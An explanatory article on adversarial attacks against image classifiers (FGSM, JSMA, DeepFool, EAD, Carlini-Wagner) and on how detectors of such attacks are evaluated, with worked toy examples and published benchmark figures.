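# Why adversarial-example detectors that catch FGSM and JSMA do worse against DeepFool and Elastic-Net attacks

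## Adversarial examples and how detectors are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Most research concerns images, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which an image-recognition network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, then labelled it as a gibbon with high confidence after researchers added a faint pattern of noise.

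A detector is a second system that checks the inputs to such a network and flags those that look altered. Many detectors catch nearly every image produced by two early attack methods, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), but often do worse against DeepFool and the Elastic-Net Attack to Deep neural networks (EAD). The difference depends partly on how the attacks and detectors work, and partly on what researchers measure when testing detectors.

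### What a classifier computes and what an attacker changes

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with one number per pixel in a greyscale image and three in a colour image. An image classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each hidden layer turns the previous layer's output into new arrays of numbers called feature maps. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "aeroplane" become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the highest logit.

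Suppose someone gradually changes the cat picture to lower its "cat" logit and raise its "dog" logit. Once the two are equal, any further step flips the label. The decision boundary is the set of all images at which the top label changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface in that space. An adversarial example lies just across this surface from an image that the classifier labels correctly.

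An attacker starts from a correctly classified image *x* and looks for an image *x′* that gets a different label and lies within a small distance ε of *x*. The difference *x′* − *x* is the perturbation. Researchers use the distance limit as a substitute for human judgement because, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*, human perception is hard to model or test. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class. According to the review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, targeted attacks need larger perturbations and succeed less often because they have less room to find a solution.

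Researchers use four measures of how small a perturbation is: L0 is the number of pixels changed, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest single change. The example below shows all four for a greyscale image of three pixels.

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
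| +3, 0, −4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +3, +3, +3 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, +7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The second perturbation is the smallest of the three by L-infinity and the largest by L0 and L1. The third is nearly the reverse. An attack that keeps one measure low may therefore make changes that are large by another, so calling one attack's changes "smaller" than another's means little without naming the measure. Papers often rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of the original 255 steps.

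### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious defence is a classifier that labels altered images correctly. Researchers had proposed many by 2017, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that none had succeeded and gave this as the reason the field turned to detection. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how quickly attacks defeated such defences. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced, was the state of the art, but an attack defeated it within a year.

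Classifiers have since become better at labeling attacked images correctly, but with some loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust hardened classifier labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier.

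Detecting an adversarial example seems easier than classifying it correctly, since a detector need not work out the right label, but it is doubtful how much easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector could be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half as large, given unlimited computing time. Detection also has uses of its own. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to base when its classifier receives a suspicious image, and an online service that identifies malicious clients from their failed attempts, before any attack has worked.

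The detector usually runs beside the classifier and leaves it unchanged. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that receives copies of the feature maps from several hidden layers. If it flags the image, it alerts an administrator and blocks the decision the label would have triggered, such as letting a person in after face recognition.

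### Detection rate, false positives and AUC

Most detectors give each image a score for how suspicious it is, and the operator picks a threshold above which an image counts as adversarial. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of adversarial images that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Papers differ in which adversarial images they count. Xu and colleagues count only those that changed the classifier's label, and report failed attempts separately.

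To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, or AUC. This equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%. On CIFAR-10, for example, Xu and colleagues' detector has an AUC of 95.74%, and at the threshold they chose it catches 84.53% of successful adversarial images with a false positive rate of 4.93%.

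A detector can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images, 100 of them adversarial. Its detector gives every adversarial image a score of 0.8. It gives 95% of the clean images a score of 0.1 and the other 5%, perhaps blurred or oddly lit photographs, a score of 0.9. The AUC is 95%, because a random adversarial image outscores a random clean one 95 times in 100. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches all 100 adversarial images but also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about five alarms in six are false. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would leave the 495 false alarms and make the detector miss every adversarial image. On a test set with 100 images of each kind, the same detector would look excellent at a threshold of 0.5 because it would raise only five false alarms.

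If a share *p* of inputs is adversarial, and a detector has detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*, then the share of its alarms that are genuine is *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*). When *p* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *F* is tiny too. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this warning to Stefan Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that systems for detecting computer intrusions need a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The warning still applies to recent detectors. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a paper on attacks against a surgical robot, states that "AUC is not a deployment figure". Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that looks for hijacked AI agents in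 records of their actions. Its AUC was 87.9%, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

For image detectors too, the best threshold depends on how common adversarial inputs are. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared two thresholds for FGSM on CIFAR-10 in *A Few Large Shifts*. They counted a clean image as handled correctly if the classifier labelled it correctly and the detector didn't flag it, and an adversarial image if the detector flagged it or the classifier still labelled it correctly. The detector caught 57.67% of the FGSM images at a strict threshold, with a 1% false positive rate, and 95.42% at a looser one, with a 10% rate. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, the strict threshold is better, handling 91.57% of all inputs correctly against 84.73% for the looser one. If half are adversarial, the looser threshold is better, at 90.93%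 against 81.60%.

AUC is still the usual measure. It is the primary one in *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of moving detectors from one network to another. Some recent work fixes the false positive rate instead. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses clean images to set a threshold that gives a 2% false positive rate, although its test set still contains equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. A detection rate reported without a false positive rate is the least informative measure. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), two detectors catch at least 98.8% of adversarial images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the paper's upper limit on the false positive rate at the largest perturbation is 55%.

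### What the attacker knows, and which images researchers use

Test results also depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. An oblivious attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, attack it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another. An adaptive attacker ("perfect-knowledge") also has the detector's parameters and designs the attack to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

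The oblivious attacker is the weakest of the three, and Carlini and Wagner think any detector should trivially pass a test against it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, consider this attacker typical, because outsiders can rarely see a detector's results and so can hardly learn to imitate it. They also test an attacker who has access to the detector.

Threat-model names vary between papers, which makes results hard to compare. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector, which Carlini and Wagner call zero-knowledge. "White-box" often refers only to the classifier, so a white-box attacker may know every parameter of the classifier but nothing about the detector. Most of the published scores for FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and EAD come from that setting.

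Five image datasets recur in these tests. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and aeroplanes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet is the large-scale test, with bigger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.

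Good detection results on MNIST do not carry over to harder datasets. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors against their own attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that makes a classifier mislabel an image. On MNIST, both detectors caught about 98% of the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner caution against drawing conclusions from MNIST alone.

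### The claim, and what "stronger" means

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that existing detectors depend mainly on machine learning or hand-crafted measures, and that these perform "reasonably well" against "mild" attacks such as FGSM and JSMA but are less effective against "mighty" ones such as DeepFool and EAD. They are referring to six published detectors, and the claim also serves as an argument for their own detector, which outperforms the six. They add that none of the six exceeds an AUC of 91% against DeepFool or EAD on CIFAR-100. In that passage they incorrectly define AUC as "the detection rate". An operator cannot determine from an AUC of 91% how many attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable false positive rate.

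Neither DeepFool nor EAD includes a step meant to evade detectors. If a detector misses their images, that is a by-product of how the two methods change the label.

One attack can be stronger than another in at least four senses, so the labels "mild" and "mighty" do not help explain why detectors do worse against DeepFool and Elastic-Net attacks. A stronger attack may need less distortion, succeed on a larger share of images, produce wrong labels with higher confidence, or use knowledge of the detector. Xu and colleagues also use "strength" for the distortion limit ε, so a stronger adversary in their sense may change the image more.

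Improving one of these properties often worsens another. FGSM can raise its success rate by making larger changes. With a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier of Yun and colleagues still labelled 25.75% of FGSM images correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD have a setting, κ (kappa), for the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others. At κ = 0, the wrong class's logit is only just the highest. A higher κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class by pushing the image further beyond the decision boundary, which generally takes a larger perturbation.

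Wang and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane with each method, and the classifier labelled several of the results "cat". Its confidence in that label was 91.87% for the FGSM version at 8/255, 77.44% for EAD and 52.86% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. FGSM, the "mild" attack, produced the most confident mistake of the three, though this is a single picture and Wang and colleagues don't comment on the result.

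## How the four attacks choose a perturbation

FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and EAD all start from gradients. A gradient has one number per pixel value, which measures how fast some output of the network rises or falls as that value increases. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute it by backpropagation, as in training. The attacks differ in how they use the gradient to change the image and in when they stop.

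*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, divides these attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack makes the classifier as wrong as it can within a set limit on distortion. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest distortion that changes the label. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, while JSMA, DeepFool and EAD are minimum-norm attacks. The "mild" JSMA therefore has the same general aim as the two "mighty" attacks, although it measures distortion differently and takes much larger steps.

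A classifier small enough to work through by hand makes the differences easier to see. Suppose its images have four pixels, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each with a value between 0 and 1, and that it has two classes, A and B. It computes the score

*s* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 3.3

and answers A if *s* is positive and B if *s* is negative. (In a network with logits, *s* would be the logit of A minus the logit of B.) The image under attack is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 1.2, so the classifier labels it A. The gradient of the score is (3, 1, 1, 1) everywhere. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 takes 0.3 off the score, and lowering any other pixel by 0.1 takes off only 0.1. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker has to remove 1.2 in total.

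### FGSM: one step of a fixed size

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived FGSM from their argument that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, such as the score above. In a linear function, a perturbation changes the score by the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction helps. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the score then moves by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though each change stays small. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the score moves by almost 1, while no value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

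For a real network, FGSM uses the training cost *J*, which measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label *y*. The attack raises this cost in one step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇*J* is the gradient of the cost with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. A pixel value that hardly affects the output therefore moves just as far as the most important one. Software usually clips any value that would leave the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the cost for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the signed gradient instead.

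On the four-pixel image, FGSM lowers every pixel by ε. With ε = 0.3, the result is (0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the score falls from 1.2 to −0.6, well past the boundary. An ε of 0.2 would have reached the boundary exactly, but FGSM does not adjust ε to each image. An ε large enough to fool most images in a dataset will be larger than necessary for those that are easy to fool.

The L2 size of an FGSM perturbation depends on ε and almost not at all on the image's content. If all *n* values change by ε, the L2 size is ε√*n*. On CIFAR-10 this is about 1.7 when ε is 8/255 and about 5.5 when ε is 0.1, or slightly less if clipping or zero gradients keep some values from changing by the full ε.

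For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. On the full ten-digit task at the same ε, a neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM also produced a very confident mistake on Wang and colleagues' aeroplane picture.

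Researchers disagree about how linear deep networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on networks whose output is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. A clean image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along FGSM's direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. An earlier result in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) seems to conflict with this. Along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example made with their attack, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line may cross many regions while the slope changes only slightly from one to the next. FGSM measures the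 slope only once, at the original image, so it cannot adjust if the slope changes along the way.

Later attacks fix this by taking more steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small FGSM-like steps from several starting points near the image, clipping after each step to stay within ε of the original (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). AutoAttack, a standard test of hardened classifiers, runs four attacks, including versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

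### JSMA: full-size changes to a few pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents JSMA, a targeted attack designed to keep the number of changed pixels low. In each round, JSMA computes two numbers for every pixel. The first, *a*, is the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter. The second, *b*, is the rate at which the combined output of all other classes rises. A pixel is worth brightening if *a* is positive and *b* is negative, and its saliency is then *a* × |*b*|. All other pixels get a saliency of zero. To find pixels worth darkening, the attack looks for a negative *a* and a positive *b*, and the saliency is |*a*| × *b*. The saliencies for the whole image form the saliency map that gives the attack its name.

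JSMA computes a saliency map, changes the pixels with the highest saliency, and repeats. It stops when the classifier outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. In the published experiments, each change took a pixel all the way to black or white.

In the four-pixel example, suppose that A's logit is half the score, *s*/2, that B's is −*s*/2, and that the target is B. Darkening the first pixel has a saliency of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each of the others. A JSMA-style step therefore takes the first pixel from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 3, from 1.2 to −1.8. This is three times as far past the boundary as FGSM went, although only one pixel changed.

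The published algorithm selects pixels in pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, so it fails the second condition. Another has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6, so it fails the first condition. Together they have *a* = 4.5 and *b* = −5.9, so the pair qualifies. In the four-pixel image, a pair would be the first pixel and any one of the others, and setting both to 0 would lower the score to −2.3.

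On MNIST, JSMA produced the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. If each of these pixels went from black to white, the perturbation's L2 size would be about 5.6. That is less than FGSM's 7.0 at ε = 0.25, but about three times the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed for a randomly chosen target.

JSMA also changes more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction, first allowing every pixel to change and then repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least. On CIFAR-10, it changed 5.9 pixels on average to reach the easiest wrong class, while two versions of JSMA changed 20 and 25. For a random wrong class, it changed 13 on average, while the JSMA versions changed 58 and 110.

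Carlini and Wagner also identified a weakness in the version of JSMA that uses logits. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. The search over pixel pairs also becomes very slow for large images. At the image size they used for ImageNet, each round would take about 2³⁶ operations, so they recorded JSMA as failing on that dataset.

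### DeepFool: the shortest way to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary, which requires finding the smallest perturbation that reaches it. They measured size by L2. For a linear score with weights *w*, the shortest path to the boundary runs at right angles to it, and a formula gives the perturbation directly:

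*r* = −(*s* / ‖*w*‖²) · *w*

Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the four-pixel example it is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so *r* is −0.1 times (3, 1, 1, 1). DeepFool lowers the first pixel by 0.3 and the others by 0.1 each, which brings the score to exactly zero. Unlike FGSM, it changes each pixel in proportion to its influence on the score and calculates the step length from the image's score.

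A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approaches it in steps. At each step, it treats the network as linear around the current image and moves the image to where the boundary would be under that approximation. It stops as soon as the label changes. For a two-class network, this is a form of Newton's method for solving equations.

Suppose an image has one pixel, *x*, which starts at 1, and the score is *x*² − 0.25, so the boundary is at 0.5. The first step takes the pixel to 0.625, the second to 0.5125 and the third to about 0.5002. The pixel keeps getting closer to 0.5 without crossing it, so the label would never change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. In this example, that takes the pixel to 0.490 and the score to about −0.01, just inside the other class. In the four-pixel example, it takes the score from 0 to −0.024.

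With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each class's boundary and moves the input towards the nearest one. It is untargeted by design, because the nearest boundary determines the new class. The estimated distance is the gap between the logits of the current class and the other class, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. For example, the cat picture might have logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "aeroplane". If the gradient difference has length 1 for "dog" and 2 for "aeroplane", the distances are 2 and 1.5, so DeepFool changes the label to "aeroplane".

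In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. They acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. DeepFool stops at the first boundary crossing it finds, but a curved boundary may come closer to the image in a direction that the first gradient does not indicate.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD: a trade-off between distortion and the wrong label

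Carlini and Wagner treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Writing δ for the perturbation, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a penalty for not yet having the target label, and the constant *c* sets its weight. The penalty compares the largest logit among the other classes with the target's logit:

*f* = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

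At κ = 0, the penalty shrinks as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and stays at zero once the target's score matches or exceeds it. After that, only the distortion term affects the image, pulling it back towards the original. Together, the two terms keep the result close to the decision boundary. The attack searches for the smallest *c* that still produces the target label, because a large *c* makes the penalty outweigh the distortion term.

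For the four-pixel image, the ideal solution at κ = 0 is the same as DeepFool's, because both attacks minimise L2 distortion. At κ = 0.6, the attack has to push the score to −0.6, and the smallest change that does this lowers the pixels by (0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). This change has an L2 size of 0.52, compared with 0.6 for the FGSM change that gives the same score.

On real networks the two methods differ. DeepFool stops at its first success, while Carlini and Wagner run thousands of optimisation steps for each of 20 values of *c* and keep the best result. They tried seven penalty functions, and the worst, cross-entropy (the usual training cost), led to perturbations about three times as large as the best. Their attack took 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though never more than a few minutes per image.

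Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept this penalty and added L1 distortion to the quantity that the attack minimises:

*c* · *f*(*x* + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The name "elastic net" comes from statistics, where it refers to the same mixture of L1 and squared L2 terms. If β is zero, the formula reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the squared L2 distortion, so an attack that minimises L2 alone spreads small changes over the whole image. L1 distortion grows in direct proportion to the size of a change, so an attack that includes the L1 term leaves pixels with little influence unchanged.

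In the four-pixel example, raising β concentrates the perturbation on the first pixel. For β between 0 and 0.4, the best perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers the first pixel by 0.3 + β/4 and each of the others by 0.1 − β/4. At β = 0, this is DeepFool's perturbation. At β = 0.2, the first pixel drops by 0.35 and the others by 0.05 each. From β = 0.4 upwards, EAD lowers only the first pixel, by 0.4. This is also the smallest L1 distortion that reaches the boundary, because changing the first pixel lowers the score most per unit of change.

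Ordinary gradient descent rarely leaves a pixel at exactly its original value, so Chen and colleagues use iterative shrinkage-thresholding. In each round, the attack first takes a gradient step on everything except the L1 term, then compares each pixel with the original image. If the pixel has moved by β or less, the attack resets it to its original value. Otherwise, the attack shrinks the change by β.

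Suppose that *c* is 1, the step size is 0.1 and β is 0.1. The first gradient step lowers the four pixels by (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Shrinkage cuts the first change to 0.2 and cancels the other three. The next two rounds lower the first pixel by a total of 0.36 and then 0.488, while the other pixels return to their original values each time. The score is now −0.264, so the attack has succeeded, but with a larger change than necessary. Trying smaller values of *c* brings the change down towards 0.4. (The published algorithm also adds momentum, which speeds it up.)

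The published shrinkage step subtracts β, whereas the standard method subtracts β times the step size. At the paper's initial step size of 0.01, a β of 0.001 therefore weights the L1 term as heavily as a β of 0.1 would in the standard method. This helps explain why such a small β has a large effect in the experiments.

An EAD run generates many successful images, and the attacker chooses one by a rule. The elastic-net (EN) rule selects the image with the smallest combined distortion, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². The L1 rule selects the one with the smallest L1 distortion, ‖δ‖₁. The same program run with the same β can therefore produce different sets of "EAD images", depending on the rule.

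### The same image under all four attacks

The table compares the results for the four-pixel image. DeepFool appears without its 2% overshoot, and EAD with a β of at least 0.4.

| Attack | Changes to the pixels | New score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
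| JSMA-style step | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| EAD | −0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

FGSM with ε = 0.2, DeepFool and EAD all stop at the boundary, and their perturbations are the smallest possible by L-infinity, L2 and L1 respectively. FGSM with ε = 0.3 and the JSMA-style step go well beyond the boundary because their steps are too large for this image, not because of their directions. FGSM moves in the same direction with ε = 0.2 as with ε = 0.3, and EAD changes the same single pixel as the JSMA-style step, but by 0.4 instead of 1.

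### Measured distortion and success rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks by averaging the ratio of each perturbation's L2 norm to the image's L2 norm. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.12 for FGSM, about five times as large. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, it was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM, about 25 times as large.

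The choice of ε accounts for part of this gap. FGSM used one ε per network, the smallest that made the network mislabel 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool adjusted its perturbation to each image. On some datasets, FGSM never fooled the network on all the images, however large ε was.

A further experiment suggests that FGSM's larger changes make its images less like natural ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training the CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images and then tested it on clean ones. Its error rate went from 11.5% to 11.2% after training on DeepFool images, but rose to 21.2% after training on FGSM images. They attribute the increase to "overly perturbed" images that are unlikely to occur in the test data.

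To make the comparison fairer to FGSM, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, and averaged the distortion over the successful attempts. EAD used β = 0.001, and both EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 0.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
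|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.3% | 127.81 | 2.37 | 0.047 |
| FGSM repeated in ten smaller steps | 100% | 33.30 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100% | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| EAD, EN rule | 100% | 8.18 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.170 |

EAD has the smallest distortion only when measured by L1, the total change across all pixel values. Under the L1 rule, its L2 distortion is more than 50% above that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its largest change to any pixel value averages about 43 of the 255 steps, the highest in the table, compared with 12 for FGSM.

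The ratio of L1 to L2 roughly measures how widely each attack spreads its changes. If *k* values all change by the same amount, (L1/L2)² equals *k*. The averages in the table give about 2,900 of the 3,072 values for FGSM, 1,200 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 100 for EAD under the L1 rule. The true counts are probably higher for the last two, since their changes vary in size, but the order is clear. Like JSMA, EAD concentrates its changes on relatively few values, but it makes each change only as large as necessary.

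Raising β strengthens this effect but increases L2 and L-infinity distortion. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0.00001 to 0.01 under the L1 rule, the average L1 distortion on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.0 to 5.3, while L2 rose from 0.40 to 0.96 and L-infinity from 0.05 to 0.42. At β = 0.05, L1 distortion also rose, which they attributed to excessive shrinking.

FGSM's success rate was 52% because it is hard to reach a random target class in one step. It does much better when any wrong label counts as success. Chen and colleagues also tried every wrong class and kept the one that needed the least distortion, which is close to an untargeted attack. FGSM then succeeded on all 1,000 images, with an average L2 distortion of 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.36 for EAD under the L1 rule. FGSM's average ε was 0.011, or about 3 on a 0–255 pixel scale.

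Many detection tests run FGSM at a fixed ε. At 8/255 the L2 distortion is about 1.7, nearly three times the average that FGSM needed here. The factor will vary between networks, but much of the distortion in such a test comes from the researcher's choice of ε. A detector that catches FGSM at 8/255 may therefore still miss it at the smallest ε that fools the network.

Chen and colleagues left DeepFool out of their comparison because it cannot target a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner tested their own version of it against their L2 attack aimed at the easiest wrong class. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average L2 distortion was 0.85 and their attack's was 0.17. On MNIST, the figures were 2.11 and 1.36. In an untargeted test on ImageNet, they were 0.91 and 0.32. DeepFool's perturbations are small compared with those of FGSM at a typical fixed ε, but far from the smallest possible.

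Rounding can undo part of an attack when the perturbation is very small, because the attacks calculate with fractions but image files store whole numbers. On CIFAR-10, an L2 distortion of 0.21 corresponds to a typical change of about one whole-number step per value. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and, where rounding had weakened the attack, adjusted single values until it worked again. They note that earlier researchers had mostly ignored the issue, which hardly affects FGSM at an ε of 0.1.

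### How the attacks rank today

Newer attacks find smaller perturbations than any of the four. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They compared each attack's smallest successful perturbation with the smallest that any attack in the benchmark had found for the same image. An attack that always matches the best known result gets an "optimality" score of 100%. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

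The table gives CIFAR-10 scores averaged over five networks, four of which have some defence against adversarial examples. Each score is the highest that Cinà and colleagues report for any implementation of that attack.

| Attack | Distortion measure | Optimality | Best attack for that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | L1 | 70% | PDPGD, 93.2% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% | DDN, 92.9% |
| Single gradient step | L2 | 37.9% | DDN, 92.9% |
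| FGSM | L-infinity | 62.9% | APGD, targeted version, 97.6% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity version | L-infinity | 46.8% | APGD, targeted version, 97.6% |

In AttackBench, DeepFool is among the five worst entries for L2, barely ahead of a single step along the gradient, and it scores lower than FGSM for L-infinity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that the L-infinity version of DeepFool needed changes about a third the size of FGSM's on the same CIFAR-10 network as before. But they tested undefended networks and held ε fixed for FGSM, whereas AttackBench includes mostly defended networks and adjusts ε to each image. AttackBench's averages do not separate the effects of these two differences. DeepFool also stops early for L2, after about 256 forward passes and as many backward ones, leaving most of its allowed passes unused.

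EAD has done better, ranking fifth for L1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its ImageNet score of 90.7% is not far below the leader's 98%. AttackBench lists JSMA, but Cinà and colleagues did not include it among the six implementations they scored for L0. The best of those, σ-zero, reached 98.4% on CIFAR-10.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a July 2025 follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, reports that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently do best on both datasets. Most of the leading methods rescale the gradient so that its length no longer determines the length of the step, and many reduce the step size as they go. DeepFool and EAD were strong attacks when they appeared, but good performance against them doesn't show that a detector can catch the attacks that now find the smallest perturbations. Optimality scores don't measure whether smaller perturbations are also harder to detect.

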